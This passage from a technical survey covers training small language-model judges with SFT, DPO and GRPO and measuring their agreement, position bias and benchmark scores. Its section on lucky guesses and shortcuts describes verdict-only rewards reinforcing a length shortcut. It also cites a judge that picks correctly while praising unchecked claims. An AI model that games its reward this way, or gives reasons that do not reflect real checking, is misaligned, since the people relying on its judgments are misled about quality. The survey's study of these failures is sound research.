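DPO added about three points to the score in the original order, but 5.9 and 9.1 points to the stricter score that requires a correct verdict in both orders, although the training data did not include swapped copies. SFT alone had barely changed the stricter score for Qwen. However, the DPO stage was additional training, and some of its pairs taught the model to prefer better explanations, so the gain cannot all be credited to training against wrong verdicts.

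### Reinforcement learning with a checkable verdict

DPO's pairs usually stay fixed during a training run. As the model improves, it may stop making the mistakes in those pairs and start making others. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by sampling judgments from the current model. A simple program can compare each verdict with the preference label and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The developer needs no explanations from a teacher, because the model writes its own and the reward depends on the verdict.

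Many recent judges use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of judgments for the same comparison, and each one's reward is measured against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model judges the pens comparison eight times and chooses Response A in six of them. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. The advantages are:

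correct judgment: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58

wrong judgment: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

Training makes each correct judgment more likely and each wrong one less likely, with a larger adjustment for whichever result is rarer. If only one of the eight judgments had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and the advantage of each wrong judgment would have been −0.38.

If all eight judgments are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the label. (Developers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Con-J uses hints to learn from such comparisons, but basic GRPO can't use them.

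For each judgment j, the model then tries to increase:

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − λ × KL

Here ρ is the judgment's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a correct judgment has become 30% more likely, it counts as only 20% more likely, so raising its probability further brings no benefit in that update. KL measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference model, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

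Developers usually calculate ρ for each token, but every token in a judgment shares the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a false remark in a correct judgment along with the verdict.

### The rewards in J1 and JudgeLRM

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic comparisons, 17,000 from chatbot prompts and 5,000 from maths problems. For the chatbot prompts, the losing response answered an altered version of the question, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The model saw each pair of responses in both orders within the same batch and wrote five judgments per order.

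They also tried a consistency reward, which pays 1 only if the verdict is correct in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response earns a reward half the time under the simple scheme and never under this one. The results for the 8-billion-parameter judge were:

| Training | PPE Correctness, one order | PPE Correctness, both orders | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
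| Each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.6 |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 45.4 |

On PPE Correctness, a test built from questions with checkable answers, the consistency reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 4.8 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points. Position bias remained, with 28.7% of verdicts changing when the responses swapped places. J1's headline scores come from the version trained with the simple reward.

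Another of J1's experiments suggests how much results can vary by chance. Adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts changed the JudgeBench score from 42.0 to 44.9 and the RM-Bench score from 73.4 to 70.8. But rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0 under the GRPO formula above, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. Unless the two versions treated unreadable verdicts differently, much of the change was probably noise between training runs.

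Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used a more detailed reward. Their judges have 3 and 7 billion parameters and give each response a score from 1 to 10 after reasoning about it. They trained on the JudgeLM dataset, so the target scores came from GPT-4. The reward has four parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if correct, −0.5 if a score is outside the range, −1 for serious errors |
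| Ranking | 2 if the scores put the responses in the same order as GPT-4's, −1.5 otherwise |
| Closeness | 1 for an exact match, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the two scores are off by no more than 2 points in total |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as GPT-4's |

If GPT-4 gave the pens responses 9 and 3, a judge that gave them 8 and 4 would receive a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6, or 3.6. An exact match would receive 4.2, and scores of 4 and 8 would receive −0.5. The closeness and confidence rewards appear to help. Without them, the larger judge's agreement with people on PandaLM's test set fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. However, training JudgeLRM requires two numerical scores for each pair, while J1 requires only a label for the better response. JudgeLRM also learns GPT-4's habits in assigning scores.

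A preference label can also train a judge that sees one response at a time. For a pointwise version of J1, Whitehouse and colleagues had the model score the two responses separately and rewarded it when the better response scored higher. This version was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs, counting tied scores as failures, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%. In *Rubric-Arrow*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a similar judge that scores responses against written criteria. Their reinforcement learning used only preference labels, but they first used SFT on judgments from GPT-5-mini.

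### Comparing the methods on shared tests

The fairest comparison of DPO and GRPO is between J1 and EvalPlanner, an earlier judge by some of the same researchers. Both started from the same Llama models and used the same 22,000 comparisons, but EvalPlanner had two rounds of DPO. The 8-billion-parameter scores were:

| Test | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (human choices) | 55.5 | 60.3 |
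| PPE Correctness | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval, both orders | 45.3 | 48.3 |

Among the smaller models, J1 scored higher than EvalPlanner on every test, by an average of 5.6 points. At 70 billion parameters, its average advantage was only 1.8 points, and EvalPlanner was slightly better on RewardBench. The two judges also had different instructions, and EvalPlanner had to write an evaluation plan first. Training J1 on both orders of each response pair accounts for some of the JudgeBench gap, since the version trained on one order scored 36.6.

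Comparisons across other projects are much less reliable:

| Judge | Starting model | Training | Labelled comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | Qwen2-7B | DPO | 80,000 | 65.6 | 39.1 |
| J1 | Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 22,000 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| DeCert | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then DPO | 12,000 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| DeCert | Qwen3-8B | SFT, then DPO | 12,000 | 76.2 | 52.0 |

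Changing DeCert's starting model from Llama to Qwen3 raised its scores by more than nine points on each test, more than most of the differences between training methods. When both start from the same Llama model, DeCert and J1 score almost the same on JudgeBench, but J1 scores much higher on RM-Bench. Their training data also differed, with DeCert using human labels and some judgments written by GPT-4o, and J1 using synthetic pairs and its own judgments.

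JudgeLRM offers a comparison between reinforcement learning and SFT. Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 models both ways on the JudgeLM data:

| Model and training | Agreement with GPT-4 (JudgeLM test) | Agreement with people (PandaLM test) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| 3B, SFT | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| 7B, untrained | 76.9 | 64.0 |
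| 7B, SFT | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 78.3 |

Reinforcement learning was only slightly better than SFT at matching GPT-4, whose scores supplied the training labels, but it was clearly better at matching people on a different set of questions. A developer who tested the 3-billion-parameter judge only against GPT-4 would have seen little reason to use reinforcement learning.

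The order of the output may explain part of this result. In Chen and colleagues' example, the SFT judge writes its scores first and then a short comment, while JudgeLRM reasons first. A fairer test would have included an SFT judge trained to write its explanation before its scores.

Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most when a comparison requires reasoning. Across PandaLM's five subject categories, JudgeLRM's F1 advantage over SFT ranged from zero for office software, where 7% of comparisons needed reasoning, to 4.5 points for entertainment and media, where 29% did. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five categories and on a language model's ratings of how much reasoning each comparison needed. For a comparison involving the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, the rating model labelled the judgment straightforward and gave x = 2 as correct, although substituting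 2 into the left side gives −20.

### Lucky guesses and shortcuts

Lucky guesses weaken a reward based only on the verdict, just as they weaken Con-J's filter. When a lucky guess is rewarded, GRPO reinforces the reasons given before it, whether or not they are sound.

The effects of luck tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the effects of a shortcut do not. If the longer response wins 60% of the training pairs, a judge that favours length will earn more reward than one that guesses at random, and training will reinforce the habit. On the pens problem, the same habit would favour the $24 answer.

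Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe how OpenAI's o3-mini compared two sets of advertisements with a 100-character limit. It chose the right set but praised the emojis and a heading that claimed the ads were under the limit, without checking their length. It gave none of the four reasons people had listed, while the larger o3 gave three.

They also found that training a judge on verdicts alone reduced its agreement with human reasons to 25%, compared with 37% for a judge whose reward also depended on its reasons. The verdict-only reward in *RightDiff* had a similar effect.

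DPO has the same weakness when the developer sorts judgments by verdict, as in Con-J. This puts lucky guesses among the preferred outputs and careful judgments with one slip at the end among the rejected ones. Both methods also depend on the label being correct. If it wrongly favours Response B, every judgment that gets the arithmetic right will count as a mistake.

### When the extra training is worth it

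DPO is usually worth trying after SFT. It beat SFT alone in the tests of Con-J, SFR-Judge and DeCert. Adding it can take little extra work, because a developer who samples several judgments per comparison and keeps only the correct ones for SFT already has the incorrect ones that DPO needs. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) also found DPO consistently more effective than SFT, though their models learned from pairs of responses and did not write judgments.

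SFR-Judge can also be a better starting point for further training than an ordinary Llama model. Wang and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version further DPO training on 12,500 comparisons of answers based on supplied documents. It reached 55.6% on ContextualJudgeBench, which tests such comparisons, while the Llama model reached 45.2% after the same training.

SFT may be enough for a narrow standard if the data contains the right contrasts. Zangooei and colleagues used only SFT to train their six yes-or-no judges. Their training data had no examples of bad judgments, but it included counterfactual pairs that illustrated the difference between a pass and a fail.

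The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when judging requires calculation or careful checking, the labels are reliable and the starting model is sometimes right. Evidence from a task other than judging suggests that sampling fresh attempts helps in itself. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a counting task. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. Three rounds of SFT, with new answers each time, closed only about 30% of the largest gap.

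GRPO takes much more computing than SFT, however. J1 generated about 220,000 judgments in each pass through its 22,000 comparisons, and each judgment was roughly 500 tokens long by the end of training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for judges that reason before answering, SFT took about 160 to 240 card-hours on Nvidia A100 graphics cards to reach its best result, while GRPO took about 640 to 1,280. A developer with a fixed budget could use SFT and spend the difference on better labels, a stronger starting model or a round of DPO. None of these studies tested whether GRPO would still produce a better judge than this alternative.

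## Measuring agreement with people and with stronger models

Comparing judges requires knowing what each score measures, because one set of verdicts can produce several scores. A judge that looks 75% accurate may be only 62.5% accurate if it has to be right in both presentation orders. Similarly, "90% agreement" may mean agreement with people or only with the model that supplied the training labels.

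### Accuracy, kappa and alpha

Suppose a person and a judge each choose the better response in 200 pairs, with Response A always shown first:

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses A | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Person chooses B | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the preference label, which here is the person's choice. The verdict matches the label on 150 of the 200 pairs, so accuracy is 75%.

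Some of those matches could be luck. The person chooses A 60% of the time and the judge 65%. If both chose at those rates without reading anything, they would agree on A in 39% of pairs (0.60 × 0.65) and on B in 14% (0.40 × 0.35), so chance agreement is 53%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge gets from that level towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

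A judge that always answered A would have an accuracy of 60% but a kappa of 0.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement comes from pooling everyone's choices. Of the 400 choices in the table, 250 are A and 150 are B, so two drawn at random would differ 47% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.47, which is also 0.47. Unlike kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count a small gap between ratings as less disagreement than a large one, which suited the scores from −2 to 2 that Wang and Lee collected. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a version that squares the gap between two ratings, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

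Kappa is hard to interpret when almost every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a similar problem in RewardBench. The usual loading code always puts the better response in position A, which gives every judge a kappa of 0. With the positions randomised, 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers spot such cases.

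Correlation is a weaker test than agreement. If a judge gave every answer one point less than people did, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs but never match. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed a test of agreement based on kappa.

### Position bias and consistent accuracy

The verdicts in the table come from a single order. Suppose the developer swaps the responses and runs the judge again, and 25 of the 150 correct verdicts flip to the other response. The judge is then right in both orders on 125 pairs, a consistent accuracy of 62.5%. If 10 of the 50 wrong verdicts flip too, the same judge has all of these scores:

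| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original order | 150/200 | 75% |
| Accuracy in the swapped order | (125 + 10)/200 | 67.5% |
| Average of the two orders | (75 + 67.5)/2 | 71.25% |
| Consistent accuracy | 125/200 | 62.5% |
| Flip rate | (25 + 10)/200 | 17.5% |

The average is a common choice. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score judges that compare records of AI agents at work. It is more lenient than consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first response gets 50% on the average and 0% on consistent accuracy, while one that guesses at random gets 50% and 25%. The untrained Llama model's consistent accuracy of 30.2% on PPE Correctness in the J1 experiments was therefore barely better than guessing.

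The flip rate shows how often the order matters but not which position benefits. Position bias can be measured as:

position bias = |share of verdicts for the first response − 0.5|

The share counts verdicts from both orders. Suppose that on 28 of the 35 flipped pairs the judge chose whichever response came first, and on the other 7 whichever came second. The first response then wins 221 of 400 verdicts, or 55%, and the bias is 0.05. If the flips had split evenly, the bias would be 0, although the order would still have changed the verdict on 35 pairs.

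Judges differ in which position they favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected it. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 142 pairs, and its choices were more balanced, with the second summary chosen in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that picked the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts. The human ratings in HelpSteer3-Preference show almost no preference for either position, averaging −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

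Running a judge repeatedly with the responses in the same order will not reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, the starting point for several of the trained judges, was the most repeatable of the judges they reran, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs. It also had the worst position bias, at 0.192. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. These flip rates are easier to interpret than the 0.192, which ties or a different calculation must have affected, because without ties the formula above cannot give a bias larger than half the flip rate. The model ran with its thinking mode off, so the results may not apply to judges that reason first.

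A judge with a strong position bias may still respond to quality. When *OSCAR* included position in its statistical model of 20 judges, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th in estimated sensitivity to quality. Swap augmentation can reduce the bias during training, and the developer can measure what remains by running the judge on each pair in both orders at test time.

### What ties do to each measure

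Neither the person nor the judge declared a tie in the 200 pairs. Suppose the developer adds 40 pairs that the person calls ties. The judge calls 10 of them ties and chooses A on 15 and B on 15. Accuracy falls to 160/240, or 66.7%, if the developer counts the ties, and stays at 75% if the developer leaves them out. Kappa falls less, from 0.47 to 0.42, because a third option reduces chance agreement to 43%. Alpha falls to 0.41. An alpha or weighted kappa that places "tie" between A and B would penalise a missed tie less than a wrong winner.

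Accuracy and kappa are hard to compare when only one of them includes ties. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% accuracy on MT-Bench have a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with chance agreement of one-third, the figure they use, 85% accuracy would give a kappa of 0.78. Their accuracy excludes pairs that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on about two-thirds of pairs when ties were included. At the same chance agreement, that would give a kappa of 0.50, so ties probably explain much of the gap.

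A judge should give the same verdict, whether a preference for one response or a tie, when the two responses swap positions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, the eight untrained judges were inconsistent on 31% of judgments on average, and even the best was inconsistent on 24%.

Some developers record a flipped verdict as a tie, as Han and Kim (2026) did in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. The judge then gets no credit if people chose a winner, as consistent accuracy requires, but it gets credit for contradictory verdicts if people called the pair a tie. Han and Kim avoided this problem by leaving out pairs for which people chose no winner. A developer who keeps such pairs can avoid it by giving credit on them only when the judge declares a tie in both orders.

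### The limit set by label errors

A judge that is always right will still lose marks wherever the label is wrong. If a is the judge's true accuracy on two-way choices, e is the share of wrong labels, and the two kinds of error are independent, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with the labels on 74% of pairs (0.72 + 0.02). The 2% comes from pairs where the judge and the label are both wrong. A perfect judge would score 80%. Label errors also make judges look more alike. A second judge with a true accuracy of 80% would score 68%, so a real difference of ten points would appear as six.

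A judge's errors are often correlated with errors in the test labels. A judge trained on labels that favour long answers may repeat their mistakes, and a test set labelled in the same way will count those mistakes as correct. In the extreme case, if 80% of the test labels are right, a judge that matched every label would score 100% despite being wrong 20% of the time.

Estimates of label error vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, and 39% in HH-RLHF, an older human-labelled collection. If these estimates were right and the label errors were independent of the judge's errors, a judge with 90% true accuracy would agree with 85% of the labels in UltraFeedback and 59% in HH-RLHF. Calling a label wrong also assumes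 that there is a right one, but when two responses are about equally good, people can disagree without either being mistaken.

### How often people agree with one another

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.41), and all the experts judging a pair agreed 57.8% of the time. The choices were hard because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question.

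Annotators agree more on pairs selected for clarity. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the task type. Language models had already checked those pairs several times, and the researchers had discarded ambiguous ones.

People also change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged the same comparisons twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

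When the label comes from a majority vote, a judge can match it more often than two experts agree with each other, because voting removes some individual errors. So the agreement between experts is not a strict limit on automatic evaluation, though Lv and colleagues describe the agreement between theirs as a practical upper limit. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 83% of the time. Two experts will agree on about 72% of pairs, but the majority of three will be right on about 92%, so a perfect judge would match the majority that often. Similarly, in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people compared how persuasive arguments were, two people agreed 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority 72% of the time.

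A fair comparison between a judge and a person scores both against the same kind of label. If human performance is measured by how often one person agrees with another, the judge should also be scored against one person's choices. If the judge is scored against a majority vote, each person should be scored against a majority that excludes their own vote.

### Matching a teacher and matching people

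Many small judges learn from a teacher's labels, and their developers then report how often they match the teacher. This shows whether training worked, but it says surprisingly little about agreement with people. Suppose the teacher matches people on 80 of 100 two-way choices and the judge matches the teacher on 90. The judge departs from the teacher on 10 pairs, and with only two options, each departure either corrects a mistake or introduces one:

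- If all 10 fall on pairs where the teacher disagreed with people, the judge matches people on 90.
- If all 10 fall on pairs where the teacher agreed with people, the judge matches people on 70.
- If they fall at random, 2 correct a mistake and 8 introduce one, so the judge matches people on 74.

Two judges can therefore match a teacher equally well but differ by up to 20 points in their agreement with people. In *JudgeLRM*, for example, the two 3-billion-parameter judges matched GPT-4 almost equally often, but their agreement with people differed by about seven points.

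Keeping only the pairs on which several teacher models agree improves the labels, but people still disagree with some of them. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a dataset of grammar corrections in which three language models voted on each pair. Four people then checked 50 pairs with unanimous votes and 50 with split votes. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label for 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones.

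Strong models also tend to agree with one another more than with people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three judges matched people on about 70% of pairs and one another on about 80%. Han and Kim cite a larger test by the team behind Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous pairs of responses. Twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same response, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had a single vote, so some of the disagreement comes from unusual or careless voters. Still, a small judge that reproduced the models' shared preferences would score very well when tested against any of the twelve, even though users often disagreed with them.

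### A difference of three items

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (February 2026) bases the claim in its title on a difference of three test items. The company, which sells access to open models, tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The tuned model judged 186 of 297 items correctly (62.63%), and GPT-5.2 judged 183 correctly (61.62%).

The 95% margin of error for a single score is:

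1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.626 × 0.374/297) = 0.055

Each score is therefore uncertain by about 5.5 points in either direction. Because both judges saw the same items, the margin for the difference depends on d, the number of items that only one of them got right:

margin for the difference ≈ 1.96 × √d / n

Together AI does not report d, the number of items on which the two judges differed. If d was 60, the margin of error is about 5 points, five times the size of the lead. In the most favourable case, the judges differed on only three items and the tuned model won all three, but two equally good judges would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time. If the judges differed on a fifth of all items, reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 7,700 items.

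The result is also weak evidence about small judges, because the tuned model has about 120 billion parameters. Each of its 5,407 training pairs contained a question, a good answer and a bad one, and DPO trained the model to favour the good answer. For a question about flashing lights on a laptop, it learned to prefer an answer that explained them as an error code to one that called them a security feature. The training data included no examples of a judge comparing two answers. The training and test items also came from the same benchmark, RewardBench 2, so the tuned model had been trained on the kinds of question in the test, while GPT-5.2 had not.

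Tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 14 items, from 57.91% to 62.63%, which is stronger evidence than the three-item lead. But Qwen3 235B, another open model, scored 62.63% without tuning and fell to 61.28% after it. By Together AI's figures, untuned Qwen3 was about 12 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, compared with 15 times for gpt-oss-120b, so a buyer could have had most of the saving without training anything.

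The scoring rule affected the order of the judges as well. Together AI ran each pair both ways, recorded flipped verdicts as ties and counted ties as failures, so its "accuracy" is in effect consistent accuracy. It published the breakdown for the untuned judges:

| Judge | Right | Wrong | Tie | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 186 | 63 | 48 | 62.6% | 74.7% |
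| GPT-5.2 | 183 | 43 | 71 | 61.6% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 172 | 57 | 68 | 57.9% | 75.1% |

GPT-5.2 was undecided more often than Qwen3 but chose the wrong response less often. A developer who sends undecided pairs to a person might well prefer GPT-5.2.

### Judging pairs and ranking models

Developers often use a judge to find out which chatbot is better overall, and a judge can get this right even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose A and B in the table of 200 pairs are two chatbots, with their answers shown in random order. People prefer A in 60% of pairs and the judge picks it in 65%, so A wins either way. The judge's 20 errors in B's favour offset most of its 30 errors in A's favour.

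The remaining lean matters more when the chatbots are close. This judge recognises 83.3% of A's wins (100 of 120) but only 62.5% of B's (50 of 80). If those rates hold for a new batch of pairs, the developer can estimate how often people would prefer A:

true share = (judge's share + 0.625 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.625 − 1)

If the judge prefers A in 55% of the new pairs, the corrected estimate is 38%, so B is the better chatbot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this kind of correction for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Its margins of error account for uncertainty from both the new material and the human-labelled sample used to estimate the two rates. However, the rates may not apply to other chatbots. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that in a near tie, even a modest remaining bias can lead to the wrong winner.

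Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength θ and sets the chance that i beats j at:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

When the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger side wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker side is unsurprising and barely affects the ranking. When they differ by 3, the stronger side should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker side is strong evidence of a mistake. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight. In Brocai and Becker's simulations, judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs produced rankings of very different quality, and the worst rankings came from judges whose errors fell on the most unequal pairs.

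Real judges showed a similar pattern when ranking 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's consistency was 9% on the closest pairs and 46% on the most unequal ones, which was enough to recover the broad order. The best judge reached a correlation of 0.83, so the small model still had room to improve. Chatbots may be harder to rank than these texts because a chatbot's answers vary from one prompt to the next.

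Han and Kim tested chatbots directly. Five judges evaluated 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine chatbots, and Han and Kim compared the resulting rankings with one based on users' votes:

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Chatbot pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
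| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Every judge had a low kappa, partly because each comparison had only one vote, but two still produced rankings close to the human one. The two cheaper models at the top matched voters better than Opus and Sonnet did, which may mean only that the larger models judge by different criteria. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may not reflect what it can do.

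More verdicts helped only when the judge already shared the voters' preferences. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots between which voters had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably identified the voters' choice on 22 pairs. Identifying it reliably from the votes took samples of 50 or more on eight pairs. Luna failed to identify it reliably on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Checking a judge against a second one from another company removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but produced a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Han and Kim suggest first collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge fits the task.

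## Public tests for judges and how small models score

Most claims about small judges are based on four public tests: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. A score of 60% can be strong on one test and weak on another, because the tests differ in difficulty, labelling and scoring.

| Test | Contents | Source of labels | Random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 pairs | Existing datasets and deliberately built pairs, with human checks | 50% |
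| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts, most with one good and three bad responses | Programs, people or language models, depending on the subject | 25% |
| RM-Bench (2024) | About 1,300 prompts, with nine comparisons each | Known answers, code tests and human checks | 50% |
| JudgeBench (2024) | 350 pairs, each shown in both orders | Known answers and code tests | 50%, or 25% for a judge that guesses afresh in each order |

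### What each test contains

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some chat pairs are easy, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. In some hard pairs, the worse response is a polished answer to the wrong question. A typical reasoning item pairs a correct solution to a programming task with one that has a bug. If the task were to price pens at three for $2, the faulty program might not divide the number of pens by three.

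Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), takes about 70% of its prompts from real chatbot conversations that earlier tests had not used. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses explain the Greek origin, but only one follows the emoji rule, which a program can check. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. A separate category covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a judge should rate every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

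*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges notice small errors and ignore style. In one item, the correct response describes the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. The wrong response is identical except that it has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer response with the same mistake 4.66.

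RM-Bench writes each response in a concise style, a detailed style, and a detailed style with formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are easy because the correct response has the more elaborate style, three are normal because the styles match, and three are hard because the wrong response has the more elaborate style. A judge that always chose the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its overall score would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so a bias towards style is best seen in the hard score.

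For *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A typical item has a university-level question with up to ten options and two GPT-4o answers that pick different options. Other items use logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which one is correct.

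JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the correct response in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. A judge that guesses independently in each order would be expected to score 25%. JudgeLM-7B (25.1%) scored about that, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 (34.9%) scored somewhat higher, and only PandaLM (13.1%) scored lower. Tan and colleagues instead give 50% as the random score and describe most of the trained judges of the time as well below it.

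### Correctness and taste

Checking an answer and judging taste require different abilities. A judge that can't calculate may miss that $8 is the right answer to the pens question, but skill at arithmetic won't help it judge whether the reader also wants to see the working.

On questions with checkable answers, a model's accuracy at judging is close to its accuracy at solving. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The two scores differed more within subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the programming problems but judged only 59.5% of the programming pairs correctly, while in maths it judged 75.0% correctly and solved 58.9%. A small model that can't solve many of the problems is therefore at a disadvantage on JudgeBench.

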